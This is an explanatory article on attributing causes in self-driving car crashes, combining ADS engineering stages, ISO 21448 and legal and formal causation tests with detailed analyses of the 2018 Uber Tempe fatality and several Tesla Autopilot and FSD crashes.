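# Finding the causes of self-driving car crashes: perception, objectives and generalisation

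## How a self-driving car works and what counts as a cause of its crash

A self-driving car uses hardware and software to steer, brake and accelerate in place of a human driver. Engineers call this combination the automated driving system, or ADS. Some systems drive only while a person in the driver's seat watches the road and is ready to take over. Others, such as those in the robotaxis of the American company Waymo, drive with nobody at the wheel. Nearly every system has an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for.

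When a self-driving car crashes, there may be several causes at once. A sensor may have missed something, the software may have misread the sensor's data, the car may have followed a badly set priority, and the situation may have been one that nobody foresaw. Safety investigators, engineers, regulators and courts all look for "the cause", but they do not all mean the same thing by it. The same questions arise when a car breaks a traffic law or narrowly misses someone, and readers can learn just as much about how a failure happened from the official account of such an incident as from one of a crash.

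### One pedestrian, five stages

*ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024), a study of how to analyse such crashes automatically, divides a typical ADS into sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. Each stage works on the output of the one before. Suppose a woman steps off the kerb on a wet street at dusk, 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour.

The sensors produce raw signals. Cameras record pixels, lidar times the reflections of laser pulses to build a three-dimensional cloud of points, and radar measures distance and speed from radio echoes. At this stage the car has some brown pixels and perhaps a few dozen lidar points from a woman's coat, but nothing that represents the woman herself.

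Perception turns the signals into a description of the scene. A detector draws a box around the pixels that belong to the pedestrian and attaches a label with a probability, say "pedestrian, 0.9". *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (Wörmann, Bogdoll et al., 2022) describes two families of detector. One-stage detectors find the box and label in a single pass. Two-stage detectors first pick out regions likely to contain an object and then classify them, which is slower but more accurate. Tracking software links the boxes from successive frames, which adds her speed and direction to the description.

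The prediction system forecasts where the pedestrian will be. She will most probably keep walking and enter the car's lane, but she may stop. The planner compares possible manoeuvres (hold speed, brake gently, brake hard, steer around her) and chooses the one that ranks best under its objective, which is the set of penalties, weights, rules and priorities that engineers wrote or the system learned from data. The objective should penalise a collision very heavily and an uncomfortable stop only slightly. The control system turns the chosen manoeuvre into steering angle, throttle and brake pressure.

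The whole chain repeats many times a second. LAV, an open-source ADS that Feng and colleagues studied, runs its main loop at 20 cycles per second. If the car can slow by 4 metres per second every second on the wet road, it needs about 24 metres to stop. That leaves 16 metres, or a little over 1.1 seconds, between the first light from her coat reaching the car and the brakes taking hold. On a dry road, slowing by 7 metres per second every second, the car would have about 1.9 seconds.

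Newer designs separate these stages less clearly. Axios reported in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing end-to-end systems, neural networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. These networks need not produce intermediate outputs, such as a box labelled "pedestrian". *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that without such outputs, it is hard to find where an error began. Investigators can still check the recordings for gaps in the raw signals as easily as before, but it is much harder to tell a misread scene from a bad priority. If the car drives on towards the woman, the network may have no usable representation of her, or it may have one and give it too little weight, and the steering command looks the same either way.

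Companies differ in how far they go towards end-to-end learning. Waymo told Axios that pure end-to-end systems do not meet its safety bar at the scale it operates, though it has a commercial interest in saying so. In *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025), Waymo describes a compromise: training signals can flow through the whole network, but the network still produces explicit objects, their attributes and the layout of the road, which other software can check while the car drives. Waymo's system differs less from its rivals' than the marketing suggests. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* notes that part of Waymo's system is a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, and that Tesla and Wayve describe their own systems in similar terms. Another approach is to add explanations to a learned planner, as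 Kenny and colleagues (2024) did with a network that ties the planner's decisions to concepts a person can understand. They ran it on a real car.

### Where in the chain, and why there

A *sensing failure* occurs when the raw signals lack the information the car needs, for example because there is ice on a sensor. ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization, 2022), a standard on car functions that can be dangerous even when no part has broken, includes this example. A *perception failure* occurs when the signals contain the information but the system still describes the scene incorrectly. The standard's example is an automatic emergency brake that misidentifies a road sign as a vehicle ahead and slows the car on the highway.

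In an *objective failure*, the description is adequate, but the system still ranks a harmful manoeuvre first. For example, a cruise control might measure the gap to the next car correctly but settle into a gap too short to stop in, because nobody fully specified the safe distance. ISO lists this kind of incomplete headway specification among its examples.

A *generalisation failure* occurs when a part works in the conditions engineers built and tested it for but fails in others. Wörmann and colleagues describe an example in which Hasan and colleagues tested pedestrian detectors on image collections other than the ones used in training. They found that a carefully trained general-purpose object detector could outperform detectors designed specifically for pedestrians. The specialised detectors' training images had too little variety and too few crowded scenes.

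The car can also make a dangerous manoeuvre with a sensible objective if it wrongly predicts that the woman will wait at the kerb. An investigator therefore has to rule out a prediction failure before blaming the objective.

Poor generalisation can cause a failure at any stage of the chain. A camera may work in daylight but not in low sun, a detector may recognise people in summer clothes but not someone in a dark coat in rain, a forecast may be accurate for adults but not for a child on a scooter, and a set of costs may suit ordinary traffic but not a street full of fire hoses. An investigator therefore needs to find both where in the chain the error entered and why it entered there. If it entered in perception, for example, the training data may have held too few people in dark coats, a programmer may have made a mistake, or the detector may be poor in all conditions. Only the first of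 these is a generalisation failure, and establishing it requires evidence that the same detector does well in ordinary scenes, which the record of one crash cannot supply.

It can also be hard to tell which part of the system was at fault. Feng and colleagues describe a simulated run in which LAV made an emergency stop in the middle of a roundabout. Nothing hit the car, but such a stop risks a rear-end collision. One of LAV's neural networks uses camera images to estimate the probability that the car should brake, and the estimate normally stays near zero unless there is a red light. On this run a red truck, at one particular angle, looked enough like a red traffic light to raise the estimate to around 0.2. A separate line of code applies full braking whenever the estimate exceeds 0.1. The recorded numbers fit two explanations. This could be a perception failure, since there was no red light.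 Or 0.2 could be a fairly modest error, and the fault could lie in a rule that stops the car dead in a roundabout to avoid a small chance of running a light.

### When nothing is broken

LAV's code ran exactly as its programmers wrote it, so the older engineering terms for faults don't describe such cases well. The car industry's main safety standard for electronics, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions such as failed hardware and software bugs. According to ISO, that standard is based on the assumption that the function would be safe if it worked as intended. ISO 21448 covers systems that are dangerous even without such faults.

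Its central term is *functional insufficiency*. An insufficiency of specification means that the written description of what the car should do is incomplete or inadequate, as with the headway distance. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a sensor's range or a classifier's accuracy. Either kind causes harm only when a *triggering condition*, some specific feature of the situation, activates it. In the roundabout, the red truck was the triggering condition. A car whose detector misses one dark coat in a thousand may drive for months before someone in a dark coat appears in rain at dusk and the detector misses them, and an inspection afterwards would find no faulty component.

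ISO also distinguishes insufficiencies that lead directly to hazardous behaviour from those that do so only in combination with others. In one of its examples, harm occurs only if a highway assistant steers along a wrong path while the driver is not paying attention and the camera meant to detect inattention fails to detect it.

Sensing and perception failures are mostly performance insufficiencies in this scheme, and objective failures are mostly insufficiencies of specification. The scheme fits learned systems less well, because a planner that learned its priorities from recorded driving may have no written specification of them to check for insufficiencies. ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be viewed as systematic faults under the older standard, but it separates them because the remedies differ. Replacing a part or correcting a bug restores the intended design, whereas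 a functional insufficiency calls for changing the design or limiting where the car may drive.

### The but-for test

The usual test for whether a factor caused a crash is the but-for test from law, which counts the factor as a cause if the crash would not have happened without it. Knowing where in the chain a problem arose, or what type of insufficiency it was, does not show that it meets this test. The test works well when there is one decisive factor, but crashes of automated cars rarely have just one.

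In the example of the woman on the wet street, the car has 1.1 seconds to spare. Suppose that the detector lists her half a second late, the forecast then predicts for another half second that she will wait at the kerb, and the planner delays braking by a further half second to avoid reacting to a false alarm. The delays add up to 1.5 seconds and the car hits her. Removing any one of them would cut the total to 1.0 second, which is enough to stop, so each delay passes the test for a cause.

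That result is correct but not very helpful. It gives three causes equal standing, and the wet road, the speed and her decision to cross also pass the test. *Causation* (Wright and Puppe, 2016), a survey by two legal scholars, credits John Stuart Mill with the view that there is no scientific or philosophical ground for calling one of the necessary conditions "the" cause. People choose one according to their purpose.

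If each delay instead lasts 0.6 seconds, the total is 1.8 seconds, and removing any one delay still leaves 1.2 seconds, which is too long. None of the three delays is a but-for cause any more, even though every part of the system has become worse.

Wright and Puppe's standard example of this problem is a house and two fires, either of which would have burned it down. If the fires merge and destroy the house together, neither counts as a cause under the but-for test. The result is the same if the first fire burns the house down before the second arrives, even though only the first did any damage. They insist that such cases are not rare. An ADS with several layers of protection seems likely to produce them, since several layers must usually fail before anyone gets hurt.

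Another weakness of the test is that one must choose what replaces the factor one removes. Wright and Puppe ask whether a driver who was going ten miles an hour over the limit would otherwise have been driving at some other speed or playing golf. Engineers face the same choice in a counterfactual replay, in which they re-run a recorded or simulated crash with one element changed. They can swap the car's detector for a flawless one, for last year's version or for a model of human eyesight, and the car may stop in time with one but not another. The result also depends on how the outcome is described. Earlier braking might have reduced the impact speed from 40 kilometres per hour to 15, in which case the delay caused the severity of the injury but not the collision. But Wright and Puppe warn that if the outcome is described in enough detail, any circumstance, even the hat the victim was wearing,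 becomes necessary to it.

### Two repairs: NESS and Halpern–Pearl

In 1959 the legal philosophers Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré proposed a weaker requirement than but-for necessity. Wright (1985) developed it in *Causation in Tort Law* and named it NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) states it compactly. Let S = {A₁, A₂, …, Aₖ} be a set of events that all occurred. Then A₁ is a cause of an outcome B if S is sufficient for B and S without A₁ is not.

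When each of the three delays is 0.6 seconds, any two are enough to produce the crash, given the speed and the wet road. For example, the late detection and the bad forecast form a sufficient set. Without the late detection, that set has only 0.6 seconds of delay, which is not enough. The late detection is therefore a cause under the NESS test, and so are the other two delays by the same reasoning. When there is only one sufficient set, as with the half-second delays, the NESS test and the but-for test agree.

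*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* objects that the test needs a definition of "sufficient" and lacks one. Wright and Puppe answer that every condition in the relevant causal law must actually have been present. The second fire fails this requirement because the house had already burned down when it arrived. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) puts the idea into equations and adds that causes can form chains, in which each link is a necessary element of a sufficient set for the next. For example, ice on the lens blurs the image, so the image yields no box around the pedestrian, the planner receives no pedestrian, and the car does not brake.

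The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl started from the equations. In their approach, variables describe the situation and each variable has a rule that fixes its value from the others. They published a definition of actual cause in 2001 and revised it in 2005, after a counterexample. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it again. In that version, X = x is an actual cause of a crash C when three conditions hold:

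1. X = x and C both happened.
2. There is another value x′ for X, and a set W of other variables (possibly empty), such that changing X to x′ while holding W at its actual values w prevents C. In symbols: (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬C, where M is the model and u the background circumstances.
3. No smaller part of X satisfies the first two conditions. X may combine several factors, and this clause throws out the idle ones.

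When W is empty, the second condition is the but-for test, so every but-for cause also counts as a cause under this definition. Unlike the but-for test, the definition lets us hold other facts at their actual values.

Suppose that an ADS's detector never lists the woman (D = 1), and that its planner's costs are so bad that the car would have driven on even with her on the list (P = 1). Repairing only one of the faults would not prevent the crash. In a coarse model, where the crash happens if D or P is present, the two faults are jointly the cause and each is only a part of it. A finer model adds a variable R, which is 1 if the woman is on the list and the car drives on regardless. The crash then happens if D = 1 or R = 1. In fact R was 0, because she was never on the list. If we hold R at 0 and repair the detector, the crash no longer happens, so the detector's miss is an actual cause. The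 planner's fault does not pass the same test, because as long as the detector misses her, the car hits her whatever the costs are. Halpern finds the same pattern for a forest fire with a lightning strike and a dropped match, where the answer also depends on the variables in the model.

Holding R at 0 can be defended because the question is how this crash happened, and the planner's fault played no part in it. It can still look like cheating, since a working detector would have put the woman on the list and triggered that fault. The defence is also less useful for safety, because early faults in a chain of stages hide later ones. An engineer who repairs only the actual cause of this crash leaves the planner's fault in place to cause another.

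The two approaches often agree. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, gives conditions under which a version of the NESS test matches the Halpern–Pearl definition as it then stood. For the modified definition, *AUDITA* (2026) proves a match on monotone models, where adding a fault can never prevent the harm: a factor belongs to some minimal cause exactly when it passes the NESS test. It also gives each factor in a minimal cause a degree, equal to one divided by the number of factors in that cause. Each of the 0.6-second delays would get one half, because two of them must be removed for the car to stop in time. Real traffic is not always monotone, since a delayed car may miss a pedestrian it would have hit had it been on time.

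No theorem proves which definition of a cause is correct. Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the "right" one, and that the most anyone can do is show that a definition is useful.

### What an official finding establishes

The bodies that rule on real crashes use none of these definitions by name, and each stops at a different point.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent US federal agency that investigates significant accidents on the roads, in aviation and in other transport. It officially determines the "probable cause" of an accident, which may include more than one cause, and recommends ways to prevent similar accidents (PocketLaw, *Section 831.4 Nature of investigation*). Its investigations are not meant to determine anyone's rights, liabilities or blame (FindLaw, *§ 49.831.4 Nature of investigation*). The board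 thus selects a probable cause from the conditions that contributed to a crash, with prevention in mind. The crash might not have happened without a factor that the board left out.

An engineer's root cause is narrower, and engineers can test it directly. Feng and colleagues define it as a pair of the object outside the car that triggered the accident and the setting inside the car that made it vulnerable. They look for the smallest change to each that prevents the accident. Deleting the red truck from the simulation let LAV drive through the roundabout, as did keeping the truck and raising the braking threshold from 0.1 to 0.5. Raising the speed limit in the software from 35 to 50 kilometres per hour made no difference. The truck and the threshold are both but-for causes, but engineers focus on the threshold because they can change it. The experiment does not show that raising the threshold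 is a safe repair, because it does not measure how many real red lights LAV would miss at 0.5.

In a recall report, a manufacturer describes a safety defect across a whole fleet and its remedy to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. US law counts defects of performance as well as defects of construction, components and materials, so a functional insufficiency can qualify even if no part is broken. A manufacturer can issue a recall without any crash having occurred, and a defect shared by thousands of cars may have played no part in a particular collision. The remedy is useful evidence because it shows what the company thought worth changing, but a software update that improves detection does not prove that detection failed.

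Legal fault adds a judgement about conduct. CALI's *Negligence*, a chapter of an American casebook, separates cause in fact, a factual question for the jury, from proximate cause, a matter of policy. Wright and Puppe stress that a defendant is liable only if the wrongful aspect of their behaviour caused the injury. If a company's detector misses a pedestrian and the car hits her, the company has caused her injury in the factual sense but may escape liability if its design and testing were reasonable. It may also escape liability if the harm would almost certainly have happened anyway through something nobody is responsible for, such as black ice that would have carried the car into her even under full braking.

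## The Uber crash in Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own automated driving system (ADS). Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber test operator, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The road was dry and had working street lights. The car was travelling in the right-hand lane at just under the 45 mph (72 km/h) limit. Herzberg was walking from the median on the car's left, more than 100 metres from the nearest crosswalk.

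The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the fullest account of the crash. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, in the investigation's public docket, covers the software in more detail.

### The last six seconds

Radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 107 metres away. The ADS tracked her from then until the collision and reported no sensor fault, but its software kept changing how it classified her. It could label an object a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and at different times it gave Herzberg each of these labels except "pedestrian".

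The ADS used an object's label to predict where it would go. It combined a typical goal for objects of that kind with the object's tracking history, the positions where the sensors had already detected it. The ADS generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane. It gave an "other" object no goal and treated it as standing still. Whenever the label changed, the ADS discarded the tracking history and restarted from the object's current position. A single position gives no direction of travel, so each change removed the evidence that Herzberg was walking steadily towards the car's lane.

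| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path and response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | No predicted path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still; no history |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and travelling along the left lane |
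| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still; no history |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the ADS plans to steer round her to the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; steering round her is no longer possible; the ADS withholds braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; an alert sounds and the ADS plans a gentle slowdown |
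| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Vasquez turns the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h), and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later. The car had slowed slightly before the impact, mostly because the ADS had planned a right turn at the next junction, not because it was reacting to Herzberg.

The plan made 1.5 seconds before impact was reasonable for the scene as the software represented it, because a car can pass to the right of a stationary object at the left edge of its lane. But Herzberg was walking to the right, and 0.3 seconds later she had closed the gap that the plan relied on. The ADS still did not predict that she would cross the lane. It had classified her as a bicycle again and predicted that the bicycle would travel along the car's lane. It detected the danger only because she was already in that lane.

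This was mainly a perception failure followed by a prediction failure. The radar and lidar recorded Herzberg's position for more than five seconds before the impact. The camera signals were poorer, since she becomes visible in the ADS's forward video only about two seconds before the impact.

### Rules that worked as written

Uber's engineers chose much of what followed from the ADS's wrong labels, though they did not intend the labels themselves. For example, they chose not to have the ADS assign a goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from such a person's movement that they would cross, but only while it kept labelling them a pedestrian.

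Uber trained its operators to deal with people who crossed between junctions, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met such people. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the company allowed testing at night. The omission therefore looks more like an insufficiency of specification in an ordinary situation than a generalisation failure in a strange one.

The ADS treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would require decelerating at more than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the deceleration faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, it withheld braking for one second, which Uber called *action suppression*. During that second, the ADS checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path, or the operator took over. Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the delay because false alarms could make the car brake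 or swerve violently when it didn't need to. The ADS did not alert the operator when the delay began.

When the second ended, the ADS braked as hard as its limits allowed if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, even if harder braking would have made the collision less severe.

For the last 1.2 seconds, the ADS's description of the danger was adequate. It had detected an object in its lane and predicted a collision, but its rules still ranked waiting above braking. This was a failure of the objective, though earlier errors in perception and prediction had already used up most of the available time.

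Uber had also arranged for Volvo's own safety system, City Safety, to switch off whenever the ADS was on. City Safety warns the driver of an imminent collision and then brakes automatically. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the car's brake module had no rule for choosing between two braking commands.

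### Removing one factor at a time

At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres from the point of collision. A steady deceleration of about 2.7 metres per second squared, well below the ADS's threshold for an emergency, would have stopped it in time. If the software had correctly labelled Herzberg by then and kept that label, it could have predicted from her movement that she would cross. If it had kept her tracking history, it probably would have predicted this even with the labels changing, because her successive positions showed her moving sideways. The wrong labels and the discarded history therefore both seem to pass the but-for test, although nobody has published a test of either one alone.

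The crosswalk rule is harder to judge because the NTSB describes its effect in two ways. It writes in one passage that the ADS never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because she was crossing away from a crosswalk, and in another that the ADS could identify pedestrians but would not expect them to jaywalk. If the missing crosswalk caused the wrong labels, a better rule would have prevented the crash. If the rule only affected forecasts for people already labelled as pedestrians, changing it alone would not have helped, because the ADS had labelled Herzberg as a bicycle.

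Uber tested the repairs together by running the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software, according to the NTSB's docket report. The new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the impact. It predicted that she would cross and began braking with more than 4 seconds left, early enough to avoid hitting her. This is good evidence that the sensor data contained the information the ADS needed. But Uber ran the test itself, and the result does not show which change mattered, because Uber had changed the crosswalk rule, the tracking, the emergency rules and other things all at once.

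On its own, action suppression fails the but-for test. Without it, the ADS would have determined 1.2 seconds before impact that it could not avoid the collision within its limits, so it would have sounded its alert and begun slowing gently one second sooner. Removing only the rule against braking to reduce severity would also have achieved little, because action suppression would still have delayed hard braking until 0.2 seconds before impact.

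Dropping both would still have left the limit on how fast braking could build up. Under that limit the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking, which was longer than it had. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds gives an impact speed of 30 to 35 mph. If the build-up limit is also raised to 20 metres per second cubed, the figure Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed falls to the low twenties, which might have saved Herzberg's life. The emergency rules therefore overlap, as the three 0.6-second delays do in the earlier example of the woman on the wet street.

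Uber later removed action suppression and told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased. By then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, so removing it might still increase false alarms at 45 mph.

Herzberg's decision to cross was also a but-for cause of the crash. The NTSB found that she was breaking Arizona law and that the level of methamphetamine in her blood strongly indicated impairment. The design of the median may also have contributed. The median had brick paving that looked like a pathway, next to signs prohibiting pedestrians from crossing, and the city replaced the bricks with rocks after the crash. But the NTSB could not establish how Herzberg had reached the median, so it is unknown whether the paving influenced her.

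### Volvo's simulations

The decision to switch off City Safety is the factor with the best experimental evidence. After the crash, Volvo simulated how its system would have responded, using the car's known position and speed and 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The variations had different walking speeds and crossing angles, based on the video. In each one, she walked in a straight line at a constant speed, and the driver did nothing.

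The simulated system detected her at 50 metres. It warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the impact and began to brake 1.4 seconds before it. In 17 of the 20 variations, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

Volvo's City Safety would therefore have started braking only 0.2 seconds before Uber's ADS recognised the emergency. Most of its advantage came from braking hard as soon as it detected someone in the way, which did not require it to interpret the scene several seconds ahead.

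An important weakness of the simulation is that Volvo assumed its sensors worked ideally. The crash depended on whether software could recognise a woman with a bicycle at night, and assuming ideal sensors removes much of that difficulty. The car was also at the limit of what City Safety could handle, since the system could avoid or soften collisions with pedestrians at up to 43 mph and the car was travelling at 43 to 45 mph for nearly all of the last six seconds. Volvo chose the variations to cover a range of possible movements and did not estimate how likely each one was, so 17 out of 20 does not mean an 85 per cent chance of survival.

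Physical tests support the general result. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove a standard 2017 XC90 on a closed course at the speed of the Tempe crash, towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, found that a Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology could avoid a crossing adult at up to 37 mph. The NTSB concluded that a standard XC90 might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

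These tests compare Uber's car with an ordinary Volvo that has no second driving system on board. Uber could not simply have left City Safety on, because of the radar interference and the conflict over the brakes. After the crash, it solved both problems by moving its radars to another frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which system would have priority. The realistic alternative is therefore that Uber did this work before testing on public roads, in which case Herzberg would probably have lived.

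### Why the NTSB put the operator first

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the ADS because her personal phone had distracted her throughout the trip. The contributing factors it listed first were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. It then listed Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB did not mention the misclassification, the lost tracking history or action suppression in this statement.

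The evidence against Vasquez was strong. A camera inside the car showed that she spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put her phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, including about 6 seconds before the impact, and looked up about 1 second before it. Streaming records show that a television programme was playing on her account for the whole trip. Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the ADS's tablet, but the tablet's log contains no such activity.

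The operator could also have seen Herzberg in time. Four nights after the crash, under the same lighting, police drove the car slowly towards an officer with a bicycle on the road. The driver could see the officer when the car was 194 metres from the crash site. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin braking.

That estimate looks too cautious. The NTSB appears to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from the time left before the impact. But a car braking steadily to a halt covers half the distance it would at full speed in the same time, so Vasquez could have started to brake about a second later than the NTSB allowed. Her inattention comfortably passes the but-for test if we compare her with an attentive operator.

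The NTSB also regarded errors by an experimental ADS as normal and expected, so it focused on whether the safeguards would catch them. Vasquez was the main safeguard, and Uber had designed the emergency rules on the assumption that she would act.

But the NTSB's own findings give reason to doubt that another operator in Vasquez's place would have been attentive. It writes that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and that they get worse as the automation gets more reliable. Vasquez had completed the same loop 73 times. In the autumn of 2017 Uber went from two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events, to one person doing both jobs. Uber seldom checked the videos from inside its cars, yet between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule. An ideal operator would have prevented the crash, but it is much less certain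 that a typical Uber operator, alone at night on a familiar route, would have done so.

The NTSB's six recommendations fit this second view better than its finding of probable cause does. They are addressed to Uber, NHTSA, the state of Arizona and the association of state motor vehicle administrators, and they deal with how companies manage test risks and how governments check them. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, argued in a concurring statement that the crash had been predictable, and he applied the word "complacency" both to Vasquez and to Uber's decision to remove the second operator. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) quotes the NTSB's chair, who called the crash "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not put safety first.

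### The moral crumple zone and the prosecution

The best-known criticism of blaming the operator, *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019), predates the NTSB's final report. It describes cases in which people assign responsibility for an accident to a human "who had limited control over the behavior" of an automated system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation. Elish developed the idea from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, and then applied it to Vasquez. Within days of the Tempe crash, the city's police chief had told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the operator were possible.

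The comparison is only partly convincing. At Three Mile Island the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a critical tank, so the operators acted on wrong information. Vasquez had a clear view of the road, a working brake pedal and an explicit rule against using her phone. She had enough control to prevent the crash. Elish's argument is stronger when applied to how Uber designed the job, which required one person to stay alert for hours and then react within seconds to a rare failure. The NTSB also did not protect the technology in the way Elish describes, since most of its findings about the causes of the crash criticise Uber.

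The criminal case fits her description more closely. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with Herzberg's family out of court (Ryan et al., 2024, *What's my role*). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020 (Shepardson, Reuters). On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). ABC15, a Phoenix television station, reported that the plea agreement would reduce the offence to a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

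Nobody else faced charges. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* argues that Vasquez may have been legally liable without having had enough support from Uber to be morally responsible. She accepted a plea agreement, so no jury decided whether her inattention had caused Herzberg's death.

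## Tesla crashes with crossing trailers and in poor visibility

It was clear that Uber's ADS was driving in the Tempe crash, but it is often less clear who or what was controlling a Tesla when it crashed. Tesla sells two driver-assistance systems, Autopilot and the more capable Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Both are "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed continuously while the driver remains fully responsible for the car. The driver can also press the accelerator without switching the system off. An investigator therefore has to find out who or what controlled the car before looking for a fault in the software.

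### Who was driving

At about 8 p.m. on 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph and crashed into a house, killing a woman inside. The speed limit was 30 mph, and the street ended at a junction where all traffic had to turn right. According to preliminary findings from the car's data in the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had engaged FSD but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100 per cent.

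Other sources described this differently. Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026) says the pedal "disabled" FSD. Transport Topics (2026) reports that Tesla's head of AI said the system was not engaged, although the post it quotes says only that the driver overrode it. The difference matters because pressing the accelerator in a Tesla can suspend automatic speed control while leaving automatic steering on. The driver clearly seems to have been responsible for the speed, but the NTSB has not yet said whether FSD was still steering when the car went straight on at the junction.

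The driver said he had turned on FSD while changing the music and then passed out, according to Engadget. Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter in July. The dead woman's family has also sued Tesla, arguing in part that its technology should have detected the end of the road and stopped the car. This argument applies even if FSD did not choose the speed. It raises the question of whether a car should override a fully pressed accelerator when it is heading for a house. Doing so would prevent some crashes but could also stop a driver from accelerating out of danger.

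The pedal reading comes from the car itself, so an electronic fault could in principle have produced it. NHTSA gave a general reason to doubt this on 4 December 2026, when it rejected a petition about sudden acceleration in Teslas built between 2013 and 2023. It found that driver error was the likely cause of the reported incidents (Teslarati's *Tesla gets a big win regarding 2.2 million vehicle sudden acceleration recall*). The petition did not cover the car in Katy, which was a 2025 model.

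Sometimes investigators have even less evidence. In October 2026 a Tesla drove into a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), his statement was the main evidence that FSD was driving, and investigators had not confirmed it from the car's logs.

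### Two trailers and two sets of hardware

The NTSB has investigated two fatal crashes in which a Tesla with Autopilot on drove under the side of a truck's trailer. Joshua Brown died near Williston, Florida, in 2016, and Jeremy Banner died in Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019. In both cases, the truck driver failed to give way while crossing the highway, and the Tesla did not brake.

| | Williston, 7 May 2016 | Delray Beach, 1 March 2019 |
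| --- | --- | --- |
| Car | 2015 Model S | 2018 Model 3 |
| Sensors facing forward | One camera and a radar | Several cameras and a radar |
| Image software | Mobileye, a supplier | Tesla |
| Speed and limit | 74 mph in a 65 mph zone | 69 mph in a 55 mph zone |
| Use of Autopilot | 37 minutes of a 41-minute trip | About the last 10 seconds |
| Hands on the wheel | Detected for 25 seconds of those 37 minutes | Not detected in the last 8 seconds or so |

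Tesla suggested after the Williston crash that neither Autopilot nor Brown had detected the white side of the trailer against a bright sky. If the contrast was too low for the camera, the crash was partly a sensing failure. But the NTSB's 2017 report gives a simpler explanation, that Tesla's system was not designed to identify a truck crossing the car's path. Driver-assistance systems of that period were built mainly to avoid rear-ending the vehicle ahead, and the software had learned to recognise vehicles from behind.

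The evidence of a perception failure is clearer in the Delray Beach crash. The car's forward-facing camera recorded the truck blocking its path, but Tesla told the NTSB that the software had not consistently detected and tracked the truck. Tesla also said that the car's collision warning and automatic braking were not designed to respond to crossing traffic. Better tracking might therefore have made little difference unless Tesla had also changed how the car responded to crossing vehicles.

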